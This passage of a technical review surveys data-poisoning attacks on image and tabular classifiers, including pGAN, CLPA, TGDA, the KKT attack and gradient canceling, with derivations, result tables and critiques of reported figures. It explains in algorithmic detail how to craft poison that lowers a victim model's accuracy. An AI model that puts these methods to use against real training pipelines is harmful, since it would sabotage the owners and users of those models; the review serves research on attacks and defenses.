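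### Ten classes and a budget of 3%

In one experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained pGAN on only 3s and 5s, then added the fakes to the training data of a network that classifies all ten digits, which had 10,000 training images. With 4% poison, the share of 3s that the network misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

At 4% of 10,000 training images, the attacker has about 400 fake 5s, compared with roughly 900 genuine 5s in a random sample of that size. The poison is a small part of the training set but a large part of one class, which helps explain its large effect on a single pair of digits. The network's success rate on 3s fell by up to 11 points. Since 3s make up about a tenth of the test set, that alone would lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 points. This is a small effect for an availability attack, but Muñoz-González and colleagues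 present it as an attack on one chosen kind of error. They also expect indiscriminate poisoning to become harder as training sets grow.

Lu and colleagues re-tested pGAN in 2022 under their own protocol, using the full MNIST split and a budget of 3%. They also ran it with a filter that removes the 3% of training points with the highest loss. The table compares the resulting accuracy drops, in percentage points, with those of label flipping and the back-gradient attack without the filter.

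| Model | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Back-gradient | pGAN | pGAN, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On logistic regression, pGAN did as much damage as the back-gradient attack, which has no detectability limit. On the two neural networks, it did about three and eight times as much. pGAN uses the loss on the poison itself, which takes less computation than the loss on clean data that back-gradient follows, and this did not put it at a disadvantage in this test. Part of the reason may be that back-gradient follows only a limited number of training steps. The damage was still small in absolute terms: the convolutional network's errors rose from 87 to 161 in 10,000 test images, and no drop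 in accuracy reached the 3% poisoning budget.

### What the disguise is worth

The filter removed about 1,300 images from the mixed set, slightly more than the attacker had added, so a perfect filter could have removed all of the poison. But the drops shrank by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, or one to three test images. Differences that small mean very little, because the drop varied by 0.01 to 0.07 points between runs when Lu and colleagues repeated their own attack on these models.

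A filter based on high loss misses the poisoned images even though the attacker made them by raising a classifier's loss, probably because the victim trains on the poison too. A network that has fitted the fake 5s gives them a low loss, and the images with the highest loss are then mostly genuine ones that are badly written or mislabeled.

If that is right, the discriminator may have contributed little. TGDA, whose objective has no detectability term, lost just as little to this filter on the two networks. A fair test would compare pGAN with and without the term, under the same filter and at the same budget. The 3-versus-5 experiment comes closest, and there the filter also let most of the undisguised poison through.

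Muñoz-González and colleagues found that the attack on the class pairs weakened as they gave the discriminator more weight, and it was strongest at the lowest value they tried, α = 0.1. The disguise can protect no more than the damage the poison does without a filter. At a 3% budget, that damage is 0.74 points of accuracy for the convolutional network, so its owner would regain less than one point by finding every fake image.

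Disguise makes more sense for the 3-to-5 attack, which could add 12 points of error on one digit without overall accuracy revealing the attack. It would also help an attacker who plans to poison the same source repeatedly, since a victim who finds one poisoned batch may cut off the supplier.

### Clean-label poison from a GAN

pGAN's attacker chooses the labels, and some of the fake 5s look more like 3s. Zhao and Lao (2022), in *CLPA*, tried to make GAN poison whose labels a person would accept. A generated picture has no source image whose label it could keep, so clean-label here means that the picture looks like what its label says.

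Zhao and Lao started from the mistakes that any trained classifier makes. It puts some correctly labeled pictures in the wrong class although nobody has tampered with them, and Zhao and Lao call these pictures "natural poisoned data". They generate similar pictures in two phases. In the ImageNet experiments, they took a ready-made BigGAN, a large GAN that produces photographs of a requested class, and fine-tuned it with a triplet loss. This loss compares three items and falls as the first moves closer to the second and farther from the third. Here it moves the generated pictures toward the distribution of the naturally misclassified ones.

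It isn't obvious why such pictures would do harm, since hard examples with correct labels are often the most useful ones in a training set. They help correct the model's decision boundary where it is wrong. For the attack to work, the generated pictures must differ from ordinary hard examples in some way that misleads the victim model. A GAN could create that difference by exaggerating whatever caused the original mistake, but the pictures would still have to be believable.

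Zhao and Lao report that the attack works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against several types of model, and that the poisoned images look plausible to people. They also report that the poison gets past a defense based on singular value decomposition, a matrix method that finds the direction in which examples vary most. These defenses remove the training examples that lie farthest along that direction, because poison often varies in ways that genuine data does not.

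They present CLPA as the first clean-label availability attack, which is true only if Feng and colleagues' attack, which adds noise to every training image, doesn't count as one. CLPA is also hard to rank against the other attacks because Lu and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10, at a 3% budget, doesn't include it. That comparison covers label flipping, a targeted attack adapted for availability, and TGDA.

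### Where GANs went next

Later attacks used GANs in other settings. Zhao and colleagues list a 2023 attack on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in updates. One participant's GAN-made data lowered the performance of a shared model for classifying pictures of grapevines, starting early in training. A 2024 attack inserted fake usage records into a cloud-service recommender to change its rankings. Neither case shows what a few percent of added images would do to an ordinary classifier, because the federated attacker helps train the model and the second attacker wants to change particular recommendations.

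Unlearnable examples require poisoning 100% of the training data, but pGAN and TGDA do not. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) nevertheless describes existing availability attacks as requiring 100% poisoning, unlike backdoors, which need only a small share.

Papers from 2025 use GANs for both attack and defense. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) uses one to find a backdoor trigger for an attack that changes labels but not images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of inputs with the trigger, with 0.5% of each source class poisoned and less than one point of clean accuracy lost. So small a loss would be a failure for an availability attack, which aims to reduce clean accuracy. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) proposes using the discriminator to detect both mislabeled and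 clean-label poison. The attacker in pGAN uses a discriminator to make poison look genuine, and a defender could use another to look for any remaining differences.

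## Total gradient descent ascent, 2022

pGAN raises the classifier's loss on the poison instead of the clean loss that the attacker cares about. To raise the clean loss, the attacker has to estimate how the trained weights respond when the poison changes. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which Lu and colleagues applied to poisoning in 2022, makes this estimate at every step and uses it to train a generator.

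### A game in which the attacker moves first

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a 1934 economic model in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it and chooses the best response. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022), a work on bilevel optimization, attributes the leader's advantage to moving first while knowing the follower's best response. A GAN has the same structure, with the generator as leader and the discriminator as follower.

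In the poisoning game the attacker leads by choosing the poison P, and the victim follows by training on T ∪ P. Each has a separate loss:

victim minimizes f = L(T ∪ P, w)

attacker maximizes ℓ = L(V, w)

The game is non-zero-sum because these losses differ. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would try to raise the same loss that the victim tries to lower.

This is the same bilevel problem that Muñoz-González and colleagues tackled in 2017. Lu and colleagues prefer the game form because it makes the order of moves explicit. The order matters because the poison affects the clean loss only through retraining. If both players moved at once, the attacker would have to take the weights as given and have nothing to optimize.

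Liu and Chawla applied a Stackelberg game to a linear classifier in 2009, but their attacker altered the whole training set, and they searched for a solution with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidates and keeps the better ones. Lu and colleagues' attacker leaves the original training set intact, adds a few percent more data, and uses gradients to optimize the added data.

### The derivative through the victim's response

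Write x for the poison and w\*(x) for the weights that the victim reaches by training on it. At the end of training, the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the weights is zero:

∇f(x, w\*(x)) = 0

This equation holds for every x, so its left side has to stay at zero when x changes. A small change in x affects the left side in two ways. The poisoned examples contribute different gradients, and the weights move. These two effects must cancel:

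Mᵀ × (change in x) + H × (change in w\*) = 0

M and H are the matrices of second derivatives from the formula for simpler models, and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Solving for the change in the weights gives −H⁻¹Mᵀ times the change in x. This step is called implicit differentiation because it gives the derivative of w\* without a formula for w\*.

The chain rule then gives the total derivative of the attacker's loss, which counts both the direct effect of x and the effect through the weights:

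total derivative = ∂ℓ/∂x − M H⁻¹ g

In poisoning, the first term is zero because x does not appear in the validation loss, which leaves the earlier formula, −M H⁻¹ g.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) states the conditions for this derivation for games in general. If the follower's gradient is zero at a point and the Hessian is invertible there, the follower's response is a smooth function of the leader's action near that point. The formula therefore describes how the victim adjusts only to slight changes in the poison.

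A model with one weight shows every part of the calculation. Suppose the clean data pull the weight toward 1, and the poison, with budget ε, pulls it toward x:

f = ½(w − 1)² + (ε/2)(w − x)²

ℓ = ½(w − 1)²

With ε = 0.03 and x = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The plain gradient of ℓ with respect to x is zero, since x does not appear in ℓ.
2. The victim's gradient is (w − 1) + ε(w − x). It is zero at w\* = (1 + εx)/(1 + ε), which is 1.0291.
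3. The second derivatives are H = 1 + ε = 1.03 and M = −ε = −0.03. The attacker's gradient is g = w\* − 1 = 0.0291.
4. The total derivative is −M H⁻¹ g = (0.03/1.03) × 0.0291, or about 0.00085.

For any budget ε and any x, the total derivative at the victim's optimum is λ²(x − 1), where λ = ε/(1 + ε) is the poison share. Substituting w\* into ℓ and differentiating gives the same answer.

The factor of λ² in the derivative explains part of the difficulty at small budgets. One λ arises because the weight moves only λ times as far as the poison. The other arises because the clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small change in the weight hardly raises it. At a 10% budget the derivative would be 0.0083, nearly ten times as large as at 3%. At x = 1, where the poison matches the clean data, the derivative is exactly zero. TGDA starts its poison as near-copies of clean images, so its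 first gradients are probably weak too. However, a network's loss on validation images is not exactly flat at weights fitted to different training images.

### Avoiding the inverse

The conjugate gradient method avoids inverting the Hessian by solving H v = g for the vector v = H⁻¹g. For example, take the matrix H with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and g = (1, 0):

1. The method starts at v = (0, 0). The remaining error, g − Hv, is (1, 0), and this is the first search direction.
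2. H times this direction is (2, 1). The best step length along it is 1/2, which gives v = (0.5, 0) and leaves an error of (0, −0.5).
3. The next direction is the remaining error plus a quarter of the previous direction, or (0.25, −0.5). The added quarter prevents the new step from undoing the first one. H times this direction is (0, −0.75), the best step length is 2/3, and v becomes (0.667, −0.333). The error is now zero.

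Finding v takes at most two steps with two weights but could take 450,000 in a network with 450,000 weights. In practice, the attacker stops after far fewer steps and accepts an approximate v.

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for ordinary training, also computes each product of H with a vector. The attacker takes the dot product of the gradient of f and the vector. Differentiating the result with respect to the weights gives the product with H, and with respect to the poison gives the product with M. TGDA's code follows *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (2020), in which the time and memory for each iteration grow linearly with the number of weights.

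Lu and colleagues point out that TGDA corresponds to the back-gradient attack with an unlimited number of training steps. TGDA does not have to retrace those steps, but it depends on the Hessian being well behaved. Conjugate gradient assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, whereas a deep network's loss is flat or curves downward in many. Influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian to estimate the effect of a training example, are known to be inaccurate for neural networks, as Lu and colleagues note. For deep networks, the total derivative is best treated as a plausible direction of ascent whose usefulness has to be checked with the retraining test.

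Researchers are still looking for approximations that need less computation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses TGDA's public code to test a method that replaces the Hessian with an approximation made of small, easily inverted blocks.

### Pretrain, attack, retrain

The attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker trains the generator as an autoencoder on the clean images, giving it each image together with its label. For MNIST the generator has three fully connected layers, and for CIFAR-10 it has three convolutional layers followed by three that reverse them. The attacker also trains a copy of the victim on the clean data for 100 passes and records its test accuracy.

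The second stage is the game. The attacker takes the first ε × N training images with their labels, where N is the number of clean training images, and uses them as the generator's fixed inputs. Each round then has two parts:

1. The attacker changes the generator's weights by m steps in the direction that raises the validation loss, using the total derivative. An ordinary backward pass carries the derivative from the poisoned pixels to the generator's weights.
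2. The victim takes n ordinary training steps on the clean data plus the generator's current output.

The defaults are m = 1 and n = 20, and the stage lasts 200 passes. Earlier attacks usually gave the victim one step per round. Lu and colleagues chose 20 because a deployed model trains until it converges, and a victim that has barely responded approximates that model poorly.

In the last stage the generator outputs all the poison in one pass, and the attacker tests it by retraining a victim from scratch.

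Every generated image keeps the label of its source image, so Lu and colleagues classify the attack as clean-label. But the objective does not limit how much the image can differ from its source, so a reviewer might still reject the label.

Lu and colleagues report that because the attack optimizes a generator, its running time does not grow with ε, so they could test budgets as large as the clean training set.

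The victim's size still matters, because running the procedure directly on ResNet-18 took too much computation. Instead, they split the CIFAR-10 data into eight parts, each with about 4,375 clean images and 130 poisoned ones, and ran a separate attack on each part with its own GPU. The eight generators could not coordinate, and each trained against a victim that saw only an eighth of the data. The final victim trained on all eight parts, so the measured damage is still a fair result.

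### Results at a 3% budget

The table compares TGDA with four earlier attacks on MNIST. It lists the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and the hours each attack took. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Label flipping | Min-max | Improved min-max | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.52 (0 h) | 2.55 (0.7 h) | 2.79 (19 h) | 2.53 (27 h) | 2.79 (1.1 h) |
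| Fully connected network | 0.05 (0 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 1.50 (15 h) |
| Convolutional network | 0.01 (0 h) | −0.42 (63 h) | 0.06 (246 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

The min-max attack is the zero-sum version of the game, in which the attacker raises the victim's training loss. The improved version also requires the poison to have a low loss under a set of bad weights chosen in advance. Lu and colleagues adapted both attacks, which were designed for simpler models, to neural networks.

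The label-flipping rule replaced a label y with 10 − y. As printed, this leaves every 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which is not a valid label, so the code presumably does something slightly different.

TGDA took just over three days to run and made the convolutional network misclassify 111 more of the 10,000 test images. The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and added roughly ten errors.

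On logistic regression, TGDA only matched the damage done by the improved min-max attack, though it ran far faster. Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as at least an order of magnitude faster than its predecessors. That is true against back-gradient on all three models, but TGDA was only about three times as fast as the improved min-max attack on the convolutional network, and plain min-max was slightly faster than TGDA on all three. TGDA's clearest advantage is therefore the damage it does to neural networks. It also damaged both networks more than pGAN did.

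On CIFAR-10 the comparison includes MetaPoison, a targeted attack from 2020, and error-minimizing noise.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Error-minimizing noise | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 (0 h) | 0.44 (2.2 h) | 1.13 (35 h) | 4.29 (42 h) |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 (0 h) | 0.19 (8.4 h) | 2.05 (108 h) | 5.54 (162 h) |

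MetaPoison also differentiates through the victim's training, but only two steps ahead, and averages the result over 24 models. Lu and colleagues gave it the availability objective and ran it for 60 outer steps, so part of its gap to TGDA may exist because they adapted it hastily. They left out the back-gradient attack because it was too slow to run on this dataset.

Error-minimizing noise makes images easier to fit, so that a victim relies on the noise instead of the picture. It is weak here because an image that the victim already fits well has a small gradient, and a few such images have little influence on weights that 35,000 clean images determine. TGDA was also tested as an unlearnable-example method, with altered images replacing clean ones and the zero-sum loss, which takes less computation. When all the training images were altered, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 16.65%, compared with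 19.93% for error-minimizing noise, although TGDA had no limit on the size of its changes. When a fifth of the images were altered, accuracy was still 93.22%, a loss of 1.73 points, which is less than a third of the loss the full attack caused by adding 3% poisoned data.

A few of the drops in these tables don't match the accuracies printed beside them, but the largest discrepancy is 0.17 points, for MetaPoison on the small network, and none changes the ranking. Lu and colleagues ran TGDA three times on each model, with a standard deviation of at most 0.09 points, so the differences between TGDA and the other attacks on neural networks are too large to be noise.

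If the 162-hour running time for ResNet-18 is elapsed time on eight GPUs, the attack used about 1,300 GPU-hours to poison a small dataset of 32-by-32 images. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models and datasets the size of ImageNet still require a lot of computation.

They also conclude from the MNIST results that more complex models are harder to poison, since logistic regression lost the most accuracy and the convolutional network the least. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the small network. They suggest that vulnerability depends on the dataset, and that MNIST is harder to poison than CIFAR-10.

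### Changing one part at a time

Lu and colleagues then changed one part of the attack at a time on MNIST, with the same 3% budget. In the last four rows, they varied the number of attacker steps m and victim steps n per round, but only for the two simpler models.

| Version | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack (m = 1, n = 20) | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
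| Victim moves first | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| Zero-sum loss | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Generator without pretraining | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Victim returns to its clean weights each round | 2.41 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| m = 1, n = 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
| m = 1, n = 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 | – |
| m = 20, n = 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 | – |
| m = 20, n = 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 | – |

When the victim led the game, the attack was weaker on every model, and the convolutional network lost less than half as much accuracy. Lu and colleagues infer that a victim who acts one step ahead is safer even without a specific defense, but they do not give the update rules for this reversed game. An attacker who was strictly a follower would take the weights as given and have nothing to optimize, so it is unclear what the attacker was responding to. A typical victim also cannot move first, because training starts after the data arrive.

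The zero-sum loss made the attack ineffective, and on the convolutional network the poison improved accuracy. The one-weight model shows why the attack can fail. At the victim's optimum, the clean data account for a fraction λ of the shared loss and the poison accounts for the rest, so at a 3% budget, 97% of the loss that a zero-sum attacker raises is on the poisoned point itself. The clean loss rises too in this model because there is only one weight to move, but in a neural network the poison loss can rise without the clean loss rising. The zero-sum figures for the two networks match the min-max figures in the main comparison to the last digit, so they may come from the same runs and should not count as separate evidence.

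Without pretraining, the generator's images looked unlike digits and the accuracy drops shrank to between 0.26 and 0.57 points. Lu and colleagues take this as proof that the poison has to resemble the clean data. But pretraining also gives the generator a good starting point, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Resemblance may not be essential, since the poison made against logistic regression was visibly different from clean digits and did the most damage. The poison made against the two networks did look like clean digits, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the generator was too limited to produce anything stronger.

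In the version that resets the victim, each update starts from the clean weights of the first stage instead of continuing from the previous round. Resetting reduced the damage on all three models. Continuing from the previous round lets the victim adapt to the poison over many rounds, which is closer to full retraining.

The one-weight model also fits the effect of the number of victim steps, n. If the victim stays at its clean weight of 1, g and the total derivative are both zero for any poison, which matches the near-zero damage at n = 0. With a step size of 0.1 and x = 2, one victim step produces a tenth of the correct derivative, and 20 steps produce 89% of it.

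But the strongest attack used 20 attacker steps and one victim step, which contradicts the case for a large n. It took ten times the computation of the default. Since the victim keeps its weights between rounds, it can probably stay close to its best response with only one step per round, and the extra attacker steps then bring more progress. With 20 steps for each player, the attack was weaker than the default, which Lu and colleagues don't explain. Their main tables use the default setting, so for these two models they understate by about a tenth what TGDA could do with more computation.

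### More poison, little more damage

In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues give TGDA's drops at larger budgets and add ResNet-34, a deeper network, on TinyImageNet.

| Model and dataset | Budget 3% | Budget 10% | Budget 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |

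Raising the budget from 3% to 10% more than tripled the number of poisoned images but increased the accuracy drop by only 0.20 points on the convolutional network and 0.74 points on ResNet-18. At the 10% budget, every accuracy drop in the table is less than 10 points. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, ResNet-18 still classified about 78% of the test images correctly.

Of the models the researchers attacked in 2022, only the two trained on CIFAR-10 lost more than 3 points of accuracy at a 3% poisoning budget. In 2023 they called the effect of existing attacks "underwhelming" and cited their own results as examples.

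The optimization may have failed to find strong poison that exists, as the gains from extra attacker steps suggest, or a few percent of added data may be unable to do more damage, whatever the algorithm. TGDA cannot distinguish between these explanations because it searches for effective poison without establishing an upper limit on the damage.

### Logistic regression in 2026

An upper limit is easier to approach for a model whose training has a single solution. Costa and colleagues attack such a model, two-class logistic regression, without simulating an inner loop. A standard solver searches for the poison and weights together from five random starting points and keeps the best result. The attacker maximizes the loss on the clean training data, so the attack uses no separate validation set.

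The table gives the mean accuracy drop over five random splits of each dataset, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Budget 5% | Budget 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Smarket (direction of the stock market) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| fgl (types of glass) | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| OJ (brand of orange juice) | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 28.7 |
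| College (types of college) | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 |

At a 5% budget, the drops in accuracy differ by a factor of more than twenty between datasets. The smallest drop, on Smarket, is little evidence of robustness because the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time and had almost no accuracy to lose. The same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on Biopsy and 26.0 points on Spambase. Costa and colleagues suggest that models with large margins between their scores and the decision threshold are harder to move, and that some fitted weights are more sensitive to new points, but they did not measure either effect. Since the drops vary this much within one model type, TGDA's results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not be typical of image datasets in general.

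This attack's larger figure, 26.0 against 2.79 for TGDA, does not show that it is the better attack. Its training sets had between about 64 and 1,380 examples, compared with 42,000 for MNIST, and smaller sets are easier to poison. Costa and colleagues also fixed the poison's labels in advance, half for each class, and let the attacker choose any feature values within the range of the data, including combinations that no real email or banknote would have. TGDA kept the label of each source image and was tested on ten classes.

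The attack was also fast. On seven of the datasets, all five starts together took less than a second on average, but Spambase took 68 seconds at the 5% budget.

On Spambase, raising the poisoning budget from 5% to 20% barely changed the accuracy drop, but the clean loss that the attacker maximizes rose from about 908 to 998. The extra poison made the model more confident in wrong answers or less confident in right ones without changing many predictions. TGDA also maximizes a loss, so some of the increase it achieves may not lower accuracy.

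Costa and colleagues then looked for the strongest possible attack with a solver that also computes an upper bound on the attacker's loss. If the bound equals the loss of the best attack found, that attack is optimal. None of their 128 runs, each limited to an hour, proved an attack optimal. With their new formulation, the upper bound ended between 4.2% and 78.3% above the loss of the best known attack. Even the looser bounds limit the loss that any attacker with the same budget and labels could cause on these models. TGDA provides no comparable limit for a neural network.

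## Canceling the gradient at a chosen bad parameter vector, 2023

TGDA has to keep estimating the victim's response because it isn't known in advance where training on the poison will end. An attacker can instead first choose a weight vector with poor accuracy, called the target parameters, and then look for poison that makes training stop there. Training stops where the examples' gradients sum to zero, so the poison's gradients at the target parameters have to cancel those of the clean data.

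In 2023, Lu and colleagues based an attack called gradient canceling (GC) on this condition. With a 3% poisoning budget, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA. The idea came from attacks on linear classifiers, which found their target parameters by training on wrong labels, but deep networks needed a different source of targets.

### The KKT attack

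Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked two-class linear models, mainly support vector machines. They observed that the bilevel problem becomes much easier once the attacker knows which weights to aim for. Their attack therefore uses a fast heuristic to pick bad weights, called decoy parameters, and then an optimizer to find poison that leads to them. They named it after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimization problem. Here they require the gradient of the training loss to be zero. For a strictly convex loss, this happens only at the weights that training returns.

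With the decoy parameters fixed, the gradient of the clean data is constant, so the attacker computes it once. The attacker then moves the poisoned points to minimize the squared length of the sum of the clean and poison gradients. This requires neither simulated training nor an inverse Hessian. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker can put all the poison at two locations, one for each class, without weakening the attack. The attacker therefore only has to choose two points and the number of copies of each. For a support vector machine, the remaining problem is convex once the split of poison between the classes is fixed, so they tried seven splits and kept the best.

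A good decoy has a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If its loss on the clean data is high, some other weights probably fit the mixture better, and the victim will learn those instead. To find good decoys, Koh and colleagues took test points on which the clean model had a high loss, flipped their labels, added several copies to the clean data and trained on the result. The clean model fits these points well once their labels are flipped, so adding them should not move the weights far from those that fit the clean data. Varying the loss cutoff and the number of copies gave 99 candidates on the Enron spam dataset. They dropped every candidate for which another had both a higher test error and a lower training loss, and ran the attack on the remaining 48. This procedure uses the test set, which the attacker cannot access under the protocol of Lu and colleagues.

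At a 3% budget, the KKT attack raised test error from 3% to 22.5% on Enron and from 12% to 27.8% on a set of IMDB film reviews, even though the victim filtered the data. It reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds without a GPU, while a gradient ascent attack with the inverse Hessian took 286 minutes with one. The attack could succeed without the victim reaching the decoy, and aiming at a very bad decoy that was out of reach sometimes did more damage than reaching a milder one. This finding is directly relevant to GC.

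The method is hard to extend to larger problems. It relies on the search for poison being convex, and the search over class splits grows quickly with the number of classes. A ten-class support vector machine can require poison at 90 distinct points.

### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, took their targets from the same label-flipping heuristic but replaced the search for poison with a loop:

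1. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and all the poison so far.
2. Among all possible inputs and labels, the attacker finds the point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target by the most.
3. The attacker adds that point and returns to step 1, until the largest difference falls below a threshold or the budget runs out.

A point that the current model fits badly and the target fits well pulls the next model toward the target. For convex losses with a suitable penalty on large weights, Suya and colleagues proved that the largest loss difference between the current model and the target shrinks to zero at a rate of about log T / T after T points. Their bound also includes the extra loss that the target has on the clean data, so a target that fits the clean data well is easier to approach. Unlike the KKT attack, this attack doesn't require choosing the number of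 points in advance.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of poisoned points that any attack that adds data needs. The victim learns the target weights only if no rival weights have a lower total loss on the combined clean and poisoned data. Suppose a rival's total loss on the clean data is 1,000 lower than the target's, and the target's loss on any single input is at most 2 lower than the rival's. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the attacker then needs at least 500 poisoned points. The strictest bound comes from the rival that requires the most points.

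The table gives some of their results on two-class problems. Dogfish contains 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, which a pretrained network has converted into features, and MNIST 1–7 contains 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. The last two columns give the victim's test accuracy after each attack when both use the same number of points.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Target's error, approx. | Points added (budget) | Proven minimum | KKT | Suya and colleagues |
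|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, support vector machine | 98.9% | 5% | 1,737 (13.4%) | 874 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| MNIST 1–7, support vector machine | 98.9% | 10% | 5,458 (42.0%) | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Dogfish, support vector machine | 98.5% | 10% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Dogfish, support vector machine | 98.5% | 30% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| MNIST 1–7, logistic regression | 99.1% | 5% | 756 (5.8%) | – | 96.9% | 95.2% |
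| Dogfish, logistic regression | 98.5% | 30% | 181 (10.1%) | – | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The KKT attack and the attack by Suya and colleagues did about equally well on support vector machines. The KKT attack mostly failed on logistic regression, where its search for poisoning points is no longer convex, and on Dogfish its poison improved the model. Suya and colleagues could not compute the minimum number of poisoning points for logistic regression. In three of the four table rows that have a minimum, their attack used about twice as many points as the minimum, so a more efficient attack may be possible.

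Against the same model type, the attack needed a budget of 1.8% to lower accuracy by nearly nine points on Dogfish, but 13.4% to lower it by about four points on MNIST 1–7. These budgets are much larger than those in most of the tests on deep networks, even though the models are linear and have only two classes.

This loop would be very slow on a deep network. A 3% budget on CIFAR-10 would mean training a ResNet-18 1,050 times, once for each poisoned image. Adding two copies per round halved the time and reduced the damage only a little, but the proof of convergence would still not apply because a deep network's loss is not convex.

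### Targets made by changing the weights

Training on wrong labels does not produce a bad deep network. Label flipping at a 3% budget lowered the accuracy of the MNIST networks by at most 0.05 points, and Lu and colleagues noted in 2022 that this resistance makes it hard to obtain target parameters for such models. In 2023 they therefore took their targets from parameter corruption, which directly changes the weights of a trained model.

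Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, developed this method to measure how well a trained network withstands small errors in its weights, for example from compression or failing hardware. Their gradient-based version, GradPC, has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the trained weights.
2. Among all changes to the weights within a size limit, pick the one that raises the loss most according to the gradient.
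3. Add that change to the weights.

The second step has an exact formula. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change, the best change points along the gradient. If it applies to each weight separately, every weight moves by the full limit, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For example, with a gradient of (3, −4) and a limit of 0.1, the length limit gives a change of (0.06, −0.08) and an estimated rise in the loss of 0.5. The per-weight limit gives a change of (0.1, −0.1) and an estimated rise of 0.7.

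GradPC lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 36.1% while changing each weight by at most 0.001. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, because a random direction among millions of weights is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

Lu and colleagues limited the change in the weights relative to their size. They also measured how far TGDA's poison moved the weights at a 3% budget, so the damage from the two methods can be compared.

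| Model on MNIST | Relative change, TGDA | Drop, TGDA | Drop, GradPC with change 0.5 | Drop, GradPC with change 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Fully connected network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

GradPC moved the weights less than TGDA did but caused 8 to 22 times as much damage, so bad weights exist close to the clean ones. Poison may still be unable to produce them, because GradPC writes the weights directly into the model, while a poisoner has to get the victim's own training to reach them. Lu and colleagues set out to learn whether earlier attacks were badly optimized or whether something prevents poison from producing such weights.

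GradPC may not find the most damaging weights at a given distance. At a relative change of 0.1, random changes lowered the three models' accuracy by 11.11, 15.37 and 27.13 points, while GradPC lowered it by only 2.63, 0.99 and 0.44. Sun and colleagues found the opposite, and Lu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. At a relative change of 1, GradPC did modestly more damage than random changes.

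### A strong target or an attainable one

A larger change to the weights gives a more damaging target but also one that takes more poison to produce. Lu and colleagues recommend the following procedure for balancing the two:

1. Use GradPC to make a series of targets with different relative changes.
2. Compute each target's reachability threshold τ, an estimate of the budget it requires, and discard the targets that need more than the attacker has.
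3. Run GC on the rest and keep those for which its objective falls below a tenth of its starting value.
4. Choose the target with the largest accuracy drop on validation data.

Their main experiments skip the second step at small budgets. They use one target per model at every budget, with a relative change of 0.5 for the two MNIST networks and 1 for logistic regression, where a smaller change did too little damage. The thresholds for these targets and those for the two ResNets range from 0.98 to 2.48, so each should need at least about as many poisoned images as clean ones. At a 3% budget, GC therefore aims at weights it is not expected to reach, much like the KKT attack with an ambitious decoy. The main comparison includes no milder targets at 3%, so it doesn't show whether an attainable target would have done better.

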